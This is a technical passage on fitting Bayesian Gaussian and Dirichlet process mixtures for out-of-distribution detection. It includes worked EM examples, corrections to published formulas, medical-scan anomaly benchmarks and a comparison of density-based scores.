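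$$g(\nu) = c + a \log \nu + b\nu, \qquad a = -\nu_0^2 L'', \qquad b = L' + \nu_0 L''.$$

At $\nu_0$, this curve has the same value, slope and curvature as the objective. If $a > 0$ and $b < 0$, the curve peaks at $-a/b$, which is the update in step 6.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the shape matters. Suppose half of the classes have variance 0.5 and half have variance 1.5, with 1,300 points per class and $\kappa_0$ close to zero. The pooled variance is 1. At the recommended starting value $\nu_0 = 1{,}300$, the posterior variances are 0.75 and 1.25, halfway between the class values and the pooled one. The derivatives are $L' = -0.0170$ and $L'' = -2.96 \times 10^{-7}$. An ordinary Newton step would take $\nu_0$ to about −56,000, a meaningless value. Minka's step takes it to 28.8, very close to the exact maximiser for this M-step, 29.1. The next two EM iterations give 5.7 and 5.6,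 and $\nu_0$ converges there.

Minka demonstrates the method on a closely related objective from fitting a Dirichlet distribution. Starting from 6, his update reaches the maximum at 2.593 to machine precision in four steps. Newton's method takes five steps when applied to $\log x$, and is still slightly off after five when applied to $1/x$.

The curve matches the objective in value, slope and curvature at one point, but their third derivatives usually differ, so the curve lies above the objective on one side of that point and below it on the other. Linderman and colleagues describe the curve as a lower bound, which would guarantee that the objective never falls, but a curve that crosses the objective gives no such guarantee. Minka calls his curve a local approximation and warns that another method is necessary when $b \ge 0$. In the diagonal model, $a > 0$ and $b < 0$ always hold. The full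 model has a further problem, because it requires $\nu_0 > D + 1$ and the update does not enforce this. A simple remedy is to apply the same update to $m = \nu_0 - D - 1$, which only has to stay positive.

The full and diagonal models have an alternative to EM, because the marginal likelihood in step 7 has a closed form. Bilgrau and colleagues maximise it directly over $\nu$ with a standard one-dimensional search. This avoids the approximation and is easy to program for two parameters.

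### One iteration by hand

In a one-dimensional example, three classes have 10 points each, with means −2, 0 and 2 and sample variances (with divisor 10) 0.5, 1 and 2. The overall mean is 0 and the pooled variance is $3.5/3 = 1.167$. The starting values are $\nu_0 = 10$ (the class size) and $\kappa_0 = 0.01$.

For the first class, the squared deviations sum to 5, the prior contributes $10 \times 1.167 = 11.67$, and the term for the class mean adds 0.04. The posterior variance is therefore $(11.67 + 5 + 0.04)/20 = 0.835$. The same calculation for the other classes gives the results below.

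| Sample variance | Posterior variance $\sigma_k'^2$ | $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^{-2}]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma_k^2]$ | $q_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.835 | 1.197 | −0.129 | 4.879 |
| 1 | 1.083 | 0.923 | 0.131 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 0.631 | 0.512 | 2.618 |

The average of the last column is 2.532, so the new $\kappa_0$ is $1/2.532 = 0.395$.

For $\nu_0$, the averages of the third and fourth columns are 0.917 and 0.171. The derivatives are

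$$L' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1.609 + 1 + 0.154 - 1.506 - 0.171 - 1.167 \times 0.917\big] \approx 0.0083, \qquad L'' = 0.05 - \tfrac{1}{4}(0.2213) = -0.0053.$$

The update gives $1/\nu_0^{\text{new}} = 0.1 - 0.0155 = 0.0845$, or $\nu_0 = 11.83$. The exact maximum of this M-step is at $\nu_0 = 11.84$, while an ordinary Newton step would have given 11.55. The log marginal likelihood rises from −55.3 to −51.1, almost entirely because of the change in $\kappa_0$.

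Further iterations raise $\nu_0$ slowly. It is about 24 after ten iterations and settles near 31 after several dozen, with $\kappa_0$ at 0.47. The marginal likelihood is very flat in this range. With $\kappa_0$ held at 0.47, the log marginal likelihood at $\nu_0 = 31$ is only 0.16 higher than at $\nu_0 = 10$, and only 0.11 higher than for a single variance shared by all the classes. Three variances estimated from ten points each can differ by a factor of four through chance alone, so these data provide little information about $\nu_0$.

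A simpler estimate of $\nu_0$ supports this. *Intensity-based hierarchical Bayes method improves testing for differentially expressed genes* finds the prior strength by matching the mean and variance of the log sample variances to their expected values. In one dimension with equal class sizes, the variance between classes should be

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log s_k^2) = \psi'\!\left(\tfrac{N-1}{2}\right) + \psi'\!\left(\tfrac{\nu_0}{2}\right),$$

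where the first term is sampling error and the second is the real difference between classes. The example has a variance of 0.480, of which sampling error accounts for 0.249. The remaining 0.232 corresponds to $\nu_0 \approx 9.6$, about a third of the maximum-likelihood value. With a thousand classes of 1,300 points, the two methods should agree closely if the model is right. This estimate needs no iteration, so it is also a convenient starting value for each dimension of the diagonal model.

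### The coupled model and its scale factor

For the coupled diagonal model, Linderman and colleagues also average over each class's scale factor $\gamma_k$, using a grid of values $\gamma^{(1)}, \dots, \gamma^{(P)}$. For each grid value, they run the diagonal model's posterior update with $\gamma^{(p)} \sigma_{0,d}^2$ in place of $\sigma_{0,d}^2$. They then compute a weight $w_{k,p}'$ by multiplying the marginal likelihood of the class at that value by the prior probability of $\gamma^{(p)}$. They scale the weights to sum to one and compute every expectation as a weighted average over the grid. The M-step also updates $\alpha_0$, which sets how much the scale factors vary, with another of Minka's steps.

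The grid must be very fine, because hundreds of dimensions together determine $\gamma_k$ precisely. If every dimension has the same $\nu_0$, the posterior standard deviation of $\log \gamma_k$ is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{2}{\nu_0} + \frac{2}{N_k}\right)}.$$

For 768 dimensions and 1,300 points, this is about 0.015 at $\nu_0 = 12$ and 0.002 at the starting value of 1,300. With a coarser grid, nearly all the weight falls on one point, and the scale factor can change only in jumps.

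The scale factor should enter the predictive density of a known class once. For grid value $p$, the posterior variance $\sigma_{k,p,d}'^2$ already contains $\gamma^{(p)}$ through its prior term, so the correct density is

$$p(x \mid \mathcal{D}_k) \approx \sum_{p=1}^{P} w_{k,p}' \prod_{d=1}^{D} \mathrm{St}\!\left(x_d \,\Big|\, \nu_{k,d}',\; \mu_{k,d}',\; \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\kappa_{k,d}'}\Big)\, \sigma_{k,p,d}'^2 \right),$$

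where $\mathrm{St}$ is Student's $t$ density with the given degrees of freedom, location and squared scale. Linderman and colleagues print an additional factor of $\gamma^{(p)}$ in front of $\sigma_{k,p,d}'^2$. Their prior predictive density is correct, because there $\gamma^{(p)}$ multiplies only $\sigma_{0,d}^2$.

The extra factor would make ordinary images from some classes look more like outliers. A class with $\gamma_k = 1.5$ would get predictive variances 50% too large, and with 768 features the log density of a typical image from that class would be about 28 too low. For a class with $\gamma_k = 0.5$, it would be about 118 too low. Classes of average spread would hardly change. An implementation based on the paper should leave out the factor.

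### Starting values, time and memory

Linderman and colleagues recommend starting with $\nu_0$ near the average class size and $\kappa_0$ near zero. The class covariances then start close to the shared covariance, which already works well in RMDS, and the prior only weakly constrains the class means. But $\kappa_0$ must be slightly above zero, since the marginal likelihood is zero at $\kappa_0 = 0$.

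Starting $\nu_0$ at the average class size does not always work for the full model. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class and 512 features, so a starting value of 500 would be below the minimum of 513 unless preprocessing had removed enough directions. Starting at $D + 1$ plus the average class size is always valid and gives the shared matrix a weight of about one half.

EM needs fewer iterations when each class's own data determine its covariance more precisely. In the earlier example, with 1,300 points per class and clearly different variances, three iterations were enough. In the example with 10 points per class, the posterior variances followed the prior closely, so each iteration changed $\nu_0$ only slightly.

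The next table gives roughly how much memory and computation ImageNet requires, with 1,000 classes, 768 features and 4 bytes per number. Operations are multiplications, and the coupled model has a grid of 200 points.

| Model | One EM iteration | Scoring one input | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | none | 1.4 million | 5 MB |
| Full | 450 billion | 590 million | 2.4 GB |
| Diagonal | 0.8 million | 0.8 million | 6 MB |
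| Coupled diagonal | 150 million | 150 million | 7 MB |

The full model takes a lot of computation because step 4 inverts a $768 \times 768$ matrix for every class. These inversions still take less computation than the total covariance of 1.28 million feature vectors, which the whitening step needs and which takes about 750 billion multiplications. Linderman and colleagues fit the models from stored summary statistics in minutes on CPUs, and used GPUs to compute the predictive densities.

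One can also avoid the repeated inversions by first whitening the features with $\hat\Sigma$. Only the multiple of the identity matrix and the class mean term in $\Psi_k'$ then change between iterations. One eigendecomposition of each $S_k$ is then enough for the whole fit, and each later iteration needs only a few operations per class and feature.

### Signs of a bad fit

An exact EM iteration never lowers the marginal likelihood, so a fall beyond rounding error points to a mistake in the formulas or too large a step in $\nu_0$. The misprinted term for $\kappa_0$ is one possible cause. In the example with 10 points per class and $r = 0.5$, moving $\kappa_0$ from 2.5 to 3.8 lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 22 per class in 768 dimensions. If the formulas are right, halving the step in $\nu_0$ until the marginal likelihood rises corrects the fall.

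In the full model, an estimate of $\nu_0$ close to $D + 1$ means that the classes share almost no covariance structure. Their covariances may differ more than a single prior strength can describe, or heavy tails may make them appear to differ. In either case, the density for an unseen class has very heavy tails. The marginal likelihood falls to zero at $D + 1$, so an estimate of exactly that value can come only from a numerical failure or from a program that raises smaller values to this bound. In the diagonal model, the prior variance has no mean when $\nu_{0,d}$ is 2 or less.

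A $\nu_0$ that keeps growing is less worrying, because it means the data show no clear differences between the class covariances. One can stop at a large value. Bilgrau and colleagues point out that the estimate usually stays finite even when the true covariances are equal. To test whether a finite estimate reflects real differences, they shuffle the group labels many times, refit the model each time and count how often the shuffled data give a smaller $\nu$. For image features, one should subtract each class's mean before shuffling, because differences between the means would otherwise inflate the shuffled covariances.

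Every $\Psi_k'$ is invertible as long as $\hat\Sigma$ is invertible and $\nu_0 > D + 1$, even for a class with a single image. If an inversion fails, either $\nu_0$ is too close to its bound or $\hat\Sigma$ has directions with almost no within-class variance. The preparation step checks only the total variance, so it can miss a direction in which the class means differ but the images within each class barely vary.

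Bilgrau and colleagues also warn that EM's result can depend on its starting values, and recommend trying several. The risk is greater for their algorithm, which estimates a whole matrix, than for one that estimates two numbers per model or per dimension. Running EM from two starts, one with weak sharing and one with strong sharing, is a quick check. If the runs end at different values of $\nu_0$ with nearly the same marginal likelihood, as they could after ten iterations of the three-class example, the data do not determine $\nu_0$ precisely. In that case, it is worth comparing the OOD scores from both fits before relying on either.

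## Fitting the mixture without class labels

Every fit described so far relies on a label for each training point, but some detectors have no labels to use. For example, scans of healthy people show many kinds of tissue, but nobody has labeled the tissue in each small patch. In other datasets the labels exist but one Gaussian describes a class badly, as when half the photographs of an animal show its face and the other half show a distant herd. In both situations the components have to be inferred from the features. EM then averages over which component each point belongs to, and the Dirichlet process provides the prior for the number and sizes of the components.

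### EM over memberships

In *Expectation-maximization algorithms for inference in Dirichlet processes mixture*, Kimura, Tokuda and colleagues (2011) limit the mixture to $K$ components by setting the last stick fraction $v_K$ to 1. They set $K$, usually to 100, well above the number of components they expect, and repeat four steps.

1. Compute the probability that each point belongs to each component, and add these up to get the mass of each component:

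$$r_{nk} = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x_n \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \pi_l\, \mathcal{N}(x_n \mid \mu_l, \Sigma_l)}, \qquad R_k = \sum_{n=1}^{N} r_{nk}.$$

2. Update the mean and covariance of each component, weighting every point by its membership:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{R_k} \sum_{n} r_{nk}\, x_n, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{R_k} \sum_{n} r_{nk}\, x_n x_n^\top - \mu_k \mu_k^\top.$$

3. Update the stick fractions for $k < K$, and compute the weights $\pi_k$ from them:

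$$v_k = \frac{R_k}{R_k + \alpha - 1 + R_{>k}}, \qquad R_{>k} = \sum_{l > k} R_l.$$

4. Update the concentration:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \frac{K-1}{\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big[ \psi(\alpha + 1 + R_k + R_{>k}) - \psi(\alpha + R_{>k}) \big]}.$$

The third step requires $\alpha \ge 1$, because for smaller values the prior density of $v_k$ is infinite at 1.

Kimura and colleagues describe the Dirichlet process as an implicit penalty on mixtures with many components. Multiplying out the stick fractions shows that their algorithm contains no such penalty:

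$$\pi_k = \frac{R_k}{N + \alpha - 1} \;\; (k < K), \qquad \pi_K = \frac{R_K + \alpha - 1}{N + \alpha - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, these weights equal those of an ordinary finite mixture. A larger $\alpha$ only adds $\alpha - 1$ imaginary points to the last component. Suppose three components have masses of 60, 30 and 10. An ordinary mixture gives them weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With $\alpha = 3$, the weights are 0.588, 0.294 and 0.118, and the smallest component gains weight only because it is last.

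A component's weight can still fall towards zero during the fit. Apart from the small correction for $\alpha$, each iteration multiplies the weight by the average, over the training points, of the component's density divided by the density of the whole mixture. The weight falls whenever this average is below 1, as it also does in a finite mixture. Kimura and colleagues drew 1,000 points from three two-dimensional Gaussians with weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and fitted 100 components with $\alpha = 2$. The three largest components ended with weights of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.41. The fit is good, but the prior on the weights counted as only one extra data point, and they report that $\alpha = 1$ gave very similar results.

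### Misprints in the published updates

The fourth step above includes a $+1$ that follows from the derivation of Kimura and colleagues but is missing from their printed update. Without it, successive terms of the sum cancel and leave $\psi(\alpha + N) - \psi(\alpha + R_K)$. If the last component is empty, this difference does not depend on how the points cluster, and the printed update sets $\alpha$ to the value at which the expected number of occupied tables under the seating rule is $K - 1$. For 1,000 points in three components of 400, 300 and 300, with $K = 100$, the printed update converges to about 27 and the correct one to about 0.28. The third step does not allow a value that low, so in practice $\alpha$ would stay at 1.

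A second version of the algorithm never holds all the data at once. It keeps moving averages of the memberships and of the membership-weighted features. Schulthess and Konukoglu (2025), in *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture*, use this version on batches of images, and their reprint of the formulas adds two errors and corrects one. Write $\bar p_k$, $\bar m_k$ and $\bar c_k$ for the moving averages of $r_{nk}$, $r_{nk} x_n$ and $r_{nk} x_n x_n^\top$. The original updates are

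$$\mu_k = \frac{\bar m_k}{\bar p_k}, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{\bar c_k}{\bar p_k} - \mu_k \mu_k^\top.$$

The reprint divides by $\sum_j \bar p_j$, which is 1, instead of by the component's own mass, so a component with 1% of the points would get a mean 100 times too short. The error is probably only in print, since Euclidean distances to such means would hardly have worked as well as they did in the experiments. The reprinted update for $\alpha$ includes the $+1$ that was missing, but its sum runs to the number of data points minus one instead of the number of components minus one.

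Both papers also add $\alpha - 1$ to the moving averages when they update the stick fractions. These averages sum to 1 rather than to $N$, so with $\alpha = 2$ the prior counts as much as all the data and the last component gets at least half of the weight. Dividing $\alpha - 1$ by $N$ corrects this. Over 100 runs on 10,000 points from three overlapping Gaussians, the Dirichlet process version ended with exactly three weights above 0.05 in 35 runs, and the finite mixture did so in only one. This result is hard to interpret because the difference may come from the inflated prior.

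### Variational inference and Gibbs sampling

EM estimates a single best value for each mean and covariance, while variational inference estimates a distribution over them. *Variational Inference for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (Blei and Jordan, 2006) approximates the posterior by a product of independent distributions, one for each stick fraction, each component's parameters and each point's membership. The algorithm updates one factor at a time to raise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. For instance, the stick fraction $v_k$ gets a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + R_k$ and $\alpha + R_{>k}$. The approximation uses a finite number of components, although the model still has infinitely many. Poor starting values can lead to a poor local maximum, so Blei and Jordan run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the highest bound.

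Averaging over the parameters penalises small components. With a common choice of prior, the log membership in component $k$ includes the term $-D/(2(1 + R_k))$, which accounts for uncertainty about the mean. For $D = 384$ features, this term is −32 for a component with $R_k = 5$ points and −0.4 for one with $R_k = 500$. A component with only a few points therefore tends to lose them.

Kimura and colleagues compared EM with variational inference on one small synthetic dataset, 100 points from seven two-dimensional Gaussians, and EM came closer to the true density. They also present EM as needing much less computation, but by their own count, an iteration of batch EM takes the same order of computation as a variational iteration. The saving comes from the version of EM that passes through the data once.

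Gibbs sampling draws memberships at random instead of averaging over them. One algorithm reviewed in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Neal, 2000) removes a point from its component and reassigns it. The point joins component $k$ with probability proportional to $N_k\, p(x \mid \mathcal{D}_k)$ and starts a new component with probability proportional to $\alpha\, p_0(x)$. The sampler applies this rule to every training point in turn, and a labelled detector applies the same rule to a new input. Given enough sweeps, which can be a great many, the samples follow the exact posterior, without a limit on the number of components. Neal explains that a sampler which stores a separate parameter for each point converges slowly, because a group of similar points can change its shared value only by passing through improbable states in which the points have different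 values. Other versions avoid this problem by storing one parameter per component or no parameters at all.

*Deep Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines Gibbs sampling with training a neural network that reshapes the features into rounder clusters. The paper first reduces the data to ten dimensions and evaluates only the clustering, so its results do not show whether the density would detect OOD inputs.

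### Patches of normal medical scans

Schulthess and Konukoglu use the mixture to mark abnormal regions in medical images. They train only on normal images, so labels are unavailable by design. They resize each image to 448 × 448 pixels and pass it through the small version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on natural images, which gives a vector of 384 features for each of 1,024 patches. They scale these vectors to unit length and fit 500 Gaussians with diagonal covariances by batch EM, using 12 images per batch and 40 passes through the data. About 120 to 150 components remain, and the rest fall below the weight threshold of $10^{-6}$.

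The score of a patch is its cosine similarity to the nearest surviving component mean. Interpolating the patch scores gives a value for every pixel. The method stores up to 150 prototypes, whereas AnomalyDINO, its main rival, stores the features of every normal patch and compares each new patch with all of them.

The next table gives pixel-level AUROC and, after the slash, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), both in percent. AUPR summarises how many of the flagged pixels are abnormal. The time is for one brain image.

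| Detector | Brain MRI | Liver CT | Retinal scans | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process mixture | 96.21 / 43.43 | 95.46 / 9.02 | 90.20 / 41.66 | 39 ms |
| AnomalyDINO, all normal images | 97.71 / 58.69 | 97.24 / 17.91 | 94.04 / 50.45 | 422 ms |
| AnomalyDINO, one normal image | 94.61 / 31.21 | 94.60 / 5.98 | 89.52 / 36.98 | 24 ms |
| PatchCore | 98.34 / 67.37 | 96.67 / 5.66 | 97.08 / 70.47 | 202 ms |

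On brain scans, the mixture is more than ten times as fast as the full memory bank and uses 1.6 GB of memory instead of 33.1 GB, but its AUROC is 1.5 points lower and its AUPR is 15 points lower. Few pixels are abnormal, so a detector can rank most pixels correctly and still flag many more normal pixels than abnormal ones. The liver result is the clearest example, with an AUROC of 95.46% and an AUPR of 9.02%.

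Schulthess and Konukoglu write that only the full memory bank consistently outperforms their method. That is true when both measures are considered, but by AUROC alone, PatchCore, which stores a reduced set of features from a different network, and two other baselines also outperform it on all three datasets. The mixture's advantage is that it summarises the data well with few prototypes. It beats the average result of AnomalyDINO when that method uses the 1,024 patches of a single normal image. It also doesn't depend on which image is picked, a choice that moved AnomalyDINO's AUROC on brain scans between 84.97% and 96.57%.

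The ablation compares three scores computed from the fitted mixtures. The table gives AUROC on raw features and then on features scaled to unit length.

| Score | Brain MRI | Liver CT | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the best component | 92.85 → 95.49 | 94.62 → 95.66 | 85.92 → 89.27 |
| Euclidean distance to nearest mean | 93.52 → 96.17 | 93.99 → 95.44 | 86.26 → 90.15 |
| Cosine similarity to nearest mean | 95.06 → 96.21 | 95.30 → 95.46 | 89.78 → 90.20 |

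Cosine similarity does best on brain and retinal scans, and likelihood does best on liver scans. Scaling the features to unit length helps every score, but it helps cosine similarity least because that score already ignores length.

Schulthess and Konukoglu rule out the full likelihood of the mixture because one component usually dominates it. This is expected with 384 features, because small differences per feature add up, but it is no reason to reject the full likelihood. When one component dominates, the sum over components is almost equal to its largest term, so the full likelihood would probably score about as well as the best component's likelihood does in the table. On a log scale, the two differ mainly by the log of the component's weight, which is at most 14 in magnitude with the threshold at $10^{-6}$.

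The winning score does not use the covariances, and it uses the weights only for the threshold. It also has no equivalent of the prior predictive density in the labelled DPMM score. The Dirichlet process mixture therefore serves to choose prototypes, and plain $k$-means clustering with 150 centres might choose them equally well. Schulthess and Konukoglu do not compare the two.

Their moving average could also remove rare healthy tissue from the model. It gives each new batch a weight of 0.2, so a component that receives no points keeps only 80% of its mass from one batch to the next. Starting at a weight of 0.001, it falls below the threshold after 31 batches, or 372 images. If that component represented a healthy structure that appears in very few scans, the detector would then flag the structure as abnormal. Kimura and colleagues use a step size that shrinks during training, so components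 that receive no points lose mass more slowly in later batches.

### Training data that contain outliers

Medical researchers can select normal scans for training, but an unlabelled dataset often includes some of the outliers that the detector should find. A flexible mixture may fit a separate component to these outliers and then treat similar inputs as normal. To prevent this, *Unsupervised outlier detection using random subspace and subsampling ensembles* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) fits 100 small Dirichlet process mixtures and removes the low-weight components from each.

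Kim and colleagues fit each mixture in the ensemble to a random sample of 50 to 1,000 points. They first project the sample onto between $2 + \sqrt{p}/2$ and $2 + \sqrt{p}$ random directions, where $p$ is the number of features. A random projection adds up many features, which tends to make the result more Gaussian even when the features are binary. They then use variational inference to fit at most 30 components with diagonal covariances and $\alpha = 1$.

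The pruning rule keeps a component if its weight is at least the average weight of the occupied components. If the weights are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the average is 0.20, so the rule keeps the first three components and removes the other two. It removes the component with weight 0.07 even if that component represents a genuine but uncommon kind of input. The rule would be far too severe for a dataset with many classes of unequal size, because some classes always fall below the average.

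Each pruned mixture flags a point if its log density falls below a threshold, and the ensemble classifies the point as an outlier if more than half of the mixtures flag it. One version sets the threshold at the 10th or 20th percentile of the training densities. Another sets it 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile, which avoids having to guess a cutoff percentage.

Kim and colleagues compared the ensemble with 22 other methods on 27 tabular datasets, with 3 to 400 features each. They report the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the outliers and raises few false alarms. Isolation forest, the best of the other methods on average, separates points by random splits.

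| Threshold | Dirichlet process ensemble | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.292 | 0.276 |
| Lowest 20% | 0.288 | 0.272 |
| Interquartile rule (isolation forest: its own default) | 0.259 | 0.259 |

The ensemble's lead over isolation forest at the 10% threshold depends on one dataset, Musk, where the ensemble scores 0.951 and isolation forest 0.480. Without Musk, the ensemble averages 0.266 and isolation forest 0.268. At the 20% threshold the ensemble stays ahead without Musk, by 0.282 to 0.272. The interquartile rule fails when outliers are so common that the first quartile lies among them. On two datasets where outliers make up more than a third of the points, the ensemble scores zero, while isolation forest scores 0.931 and 0.667.

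None of these datasets consists of features from a modern image classifier. With 768 features, each mixture would use between 16 and 29 directions. Suppose the features are whitened and an OOD input has a squared distance 100 above the typical value. A projection onto 20 random directions keeps on average 20/768 of that excess, or 2.6, while the squared distances of ordinary points in the projection have a standard deviation of about 6.3. A single mixture would rarely detect such an input, and the ensemble would recover only some of the missed detections because it counts votes instead of adding densities.

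### Several Gaussians per class

When labels exist but the classes are varied, the EM algorithm can fit a separate mixture to each class. Kimura and colleagues did this for image classification. They described each of five categories by a mixture fitted to local features from 100 training images and assigned a new image to the category with the highest likelihood. This was more accurate than counting how often each of a fixed set of typical features occurred. For OOD detection, the class mixtures could replace the single Gaussians in the labelled model. Each component is then estimated from fewer images, but with diagonal covariances the loss of accuracy is moderate. Splitting an ImageNet class of 1,300 images into five equal components leaves 260 images for each, which raises the relative error of a variance estimate from about 4% to 9%.

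Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Visual Categories Modeling*, train a network together with what they call a Gaussian mixture for each class. They map each image to 8,192 features, divide these into 32 groups of 256 and give every class one Gaussian per group. The score of a class is a weighted sum of the negative squared Mahalanobis distances:

$$g_c(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{32} w_i^c\, (a_i - \mu_i^c)^\top (\Sigma_i^c)^{-1} (a_i - \mu_i^c),$$

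where $a_i$ is the $i$-th group of features. In an ordinary mixture, every component describes the whole feature vector. Here each Gaussian describes a different part of it, and the sum is just one squared Mahalanobis distance whose covariance ignores correlations between groups. Each class still has a single centre, so the score cannot represent a class with two separate clusters, except insofar as training moves them together.

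With 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data, the method reached an average AUROC of 92.73% on four OOD datasets, compared with 89.67% for the best competing method. Using 8 groups instead of 32 lowered the average to 91.73%. The method's network was trained differently from the one the competing methods used, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Gaussians.

### The number of components

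The number of surviving components can differ from the number of real groups in the data, although users of these mixtures often treat the two as equal. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) fit a Dirichlet process mixture of normal components with variance 1 to data from one standard normal distribution. A single component describes these data perfectly, yet the posterior probability of a single cluster goes to zero as the sample grows.

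The reason lies in the number of ways to split off a few points. With $\alpha = 1$, moving one particular point to a cluster of its own has a prior probability $1/(n-1)$ times that of leaving all $n$ points together. There are $n$ points to choose from, which cancels the penalty. The split also costs very little in likelihood, since a new component near the old one explains the point almost as well. These splits alone keep the probability of one cluster from approaching 1. Splitting off two points, three points and so on adds further terms, and their sum grows without limit, like the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …

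In a second paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison extend the result to many other kinds of component, including multivariate Gaussians, although the general theorem establishes only that the posterior does not concentrate on the true number. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises that theorem further. A prior placed directly on the number of components avoids the problem. According to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), the estimated number then converges to the true one for Gaussian mixtures, if the data come from such a mixture.

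This hardly matters for a detector. Miller and Harrison point out that Dirichlet process Gaussian mixtures still estimate the density consistently under suitable conditions, because the extra components can have vanishingly small weights. The 120 to 150 components of the medical mixture may therefore describe normal patches well without each corresponding to a distinct kind of tissue.

### High dimensions

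Having many features causes a different problem, which also affects the density. *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Bayesian Model-based Clustering* (Chandra, Canale and Dunson, 2020) studies what happens as the number of features grows while the number of points stays fixed. If each component has its own full covariance, with a standard inverse Wishart prior whose strength stays close to its minimum, the posterior puts all the points in one cluster. If all components share an unknown covariance, it puts every point in its own cluster. Both results hold whatever the true groups are, and changing $\alpha$ does not prevent them. They are properties of the exact posterior, so a better algorithm would not help, although other statisticians had attributed such failures to slowly converging samplers.

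The second failure can arise when the prior overstates how much the class means vary. Suppose each of 768 independent features has variance 1 within classes, and the prior also gives the class means a variance of 1, when it is really 0.05. For two images of the same class, the log Bayes factor in favour of one shared component then averages −0.0145 per feature. Over all 768 features this adds up to −11, so the model usually puts the two images in separate components. A very small $\alpha$ can offset such an error when there are few features. This may be why Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ as low as $10^{-10}$ for their ten-dimensional clustering, which lowers the log odds of a new component by 23. With enough features, the error becomes too large for any fixed $\alpha$ to offset.

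Both failures change the density that a detector would use. With all points in one cluster, the mixture becomes a single Gaussian for the whole dataset, and its distance $\mathrm{MD}_0$ was little better than guessing with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. With every point in its own cluster, the density becomes a sum of identical Gaussians around the training points. It can still detect outliers, much as a memory bank does, but it needs as much storage and search time.

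How close a real application comes to these limits depends on the number of points per feature. The 8,179 normal brain images in the medical benchmark contain over eight million patches with 384 features each, so the theorem has little bearing on that mixture. It is much more relevant to a few hundred unlabelled images with 768 features, or to a detector that tries to group a handful of flagged inputs into new classes. Chandra and colleagues recommend clustering in a space of far fewer dimensions. Their model treats the observed features as noisy linear combinations of a few hidden variables and places the Dirichlet process mixture on those. They cap the number of hidden variables at the number of principal components that explain 95% of the variance. This can hurt detection, because some OOD inputs differ from the training data mainly in directions with little variance.

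## Turning densities into a score and a threshold

A fitted mixture gives each input one density per known class and one for a class not yet seen. A detector has to reduce these densities to a single score and apply a threshold to it. When classes have different covariances, the choice of score can reverse which of two inputs ranks as more out-of-distribution, even for the same fitted model.

### Four scores from one model

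The total log-likelihood is the log of the weighted sum of all the class densities. The best component's log-likelihood uses only the largest of them. A ratio score subtracts the log density under a background distribution, such as the single Gaussian that RMDS uses, from the total log-likelihood. The outlier probability compares the total with the density under a new class, so it ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of the DPMM score.

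Our example has two equally common classes in two dimensions. The narrow class has mean $(-3, 0)$ and variance 0.5 in each feature, and the wide class has mean $(3, 0)$ and variance 3.5 in each feature. Features are uncorrelated within each class, and we treat the class parameters as known. The single Gaussian for all the data then has variances 11 and 2. For a new class, we use the full model's prior predictive density with $\nu_0 = 5$ and $\kappa_0 = 0.25$, which is a Student's $t$ density centred on the origin. We set $\alpha$ so that the prior odds of a new class are 1 to 10. The test points are $P = (-3, 1.5)$, $Q = (3, 3.5)$ and $R = (-1, 0)$.

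| Score | $P$ | $Q$ | $R$ | Order, most in-distribution first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood | −4.08 | −5.53 | −5.25 | $P, R, Q$ |
| Best component's log-likelihood | −3.39 | −4.84 | −5.14 | $P, Q, R$ |
| Log ratio to the single Gaussian | 0.27 | 1.32 | −1.82 | $Q, P, R$ |
| Outlier probability | 5% | 8% | 34% | $P, Q, R$ |
| Squared distance to the nearest class | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | $Q, P, R$ |

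$R$ lies between the classes and has a similar density under both. The total adds the two densities, so $R$ scores higher than $Q$, while the best component's score uses only the larger one.

The high ratio of $Q$ is a more serious problem. In the second feature the wide class has variance 3.5 and the single Gaussian has only 2, so the background density falls faster than the class density as a point moves away. At $(3, 20)$, the log ratio is 42.9, far higher than any training point would get, even though the point is more than ten standard deviations from the nearest class. The DPMM score there is −48.3, and the outlier probability is practically 1. This failure cannot happen with a shared covariance, because the total covariance is the pooled covariance plus the between-class covariance and so is at least as large in every direction. Anyone who gives RMDS a separate covariance per class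 should therefore change the background too.

### The log-determinant

The log density of a Gaussian class contains a term that its Mahalanobis distance leaves out:

$$\log \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k) = -\tfrac{1}{2} d_k^2(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log|\Sigma_k| - \tfrac{D}{2} \log 2\pi.$$

The determinant measures how large a region the class spreads its probability over. At equal Mahalanobis distance, the narrow class in the example has seven times the density of the wide one. This is why $P$ has a higher density than $Q$ despite its larger Mahalanobis distance. $R$ is nearer to the wide class in Mahalanobis distance but has a higher density under the narrow class. When all classes share a covariance, the determinant is the same for each and does not affect the ranking.

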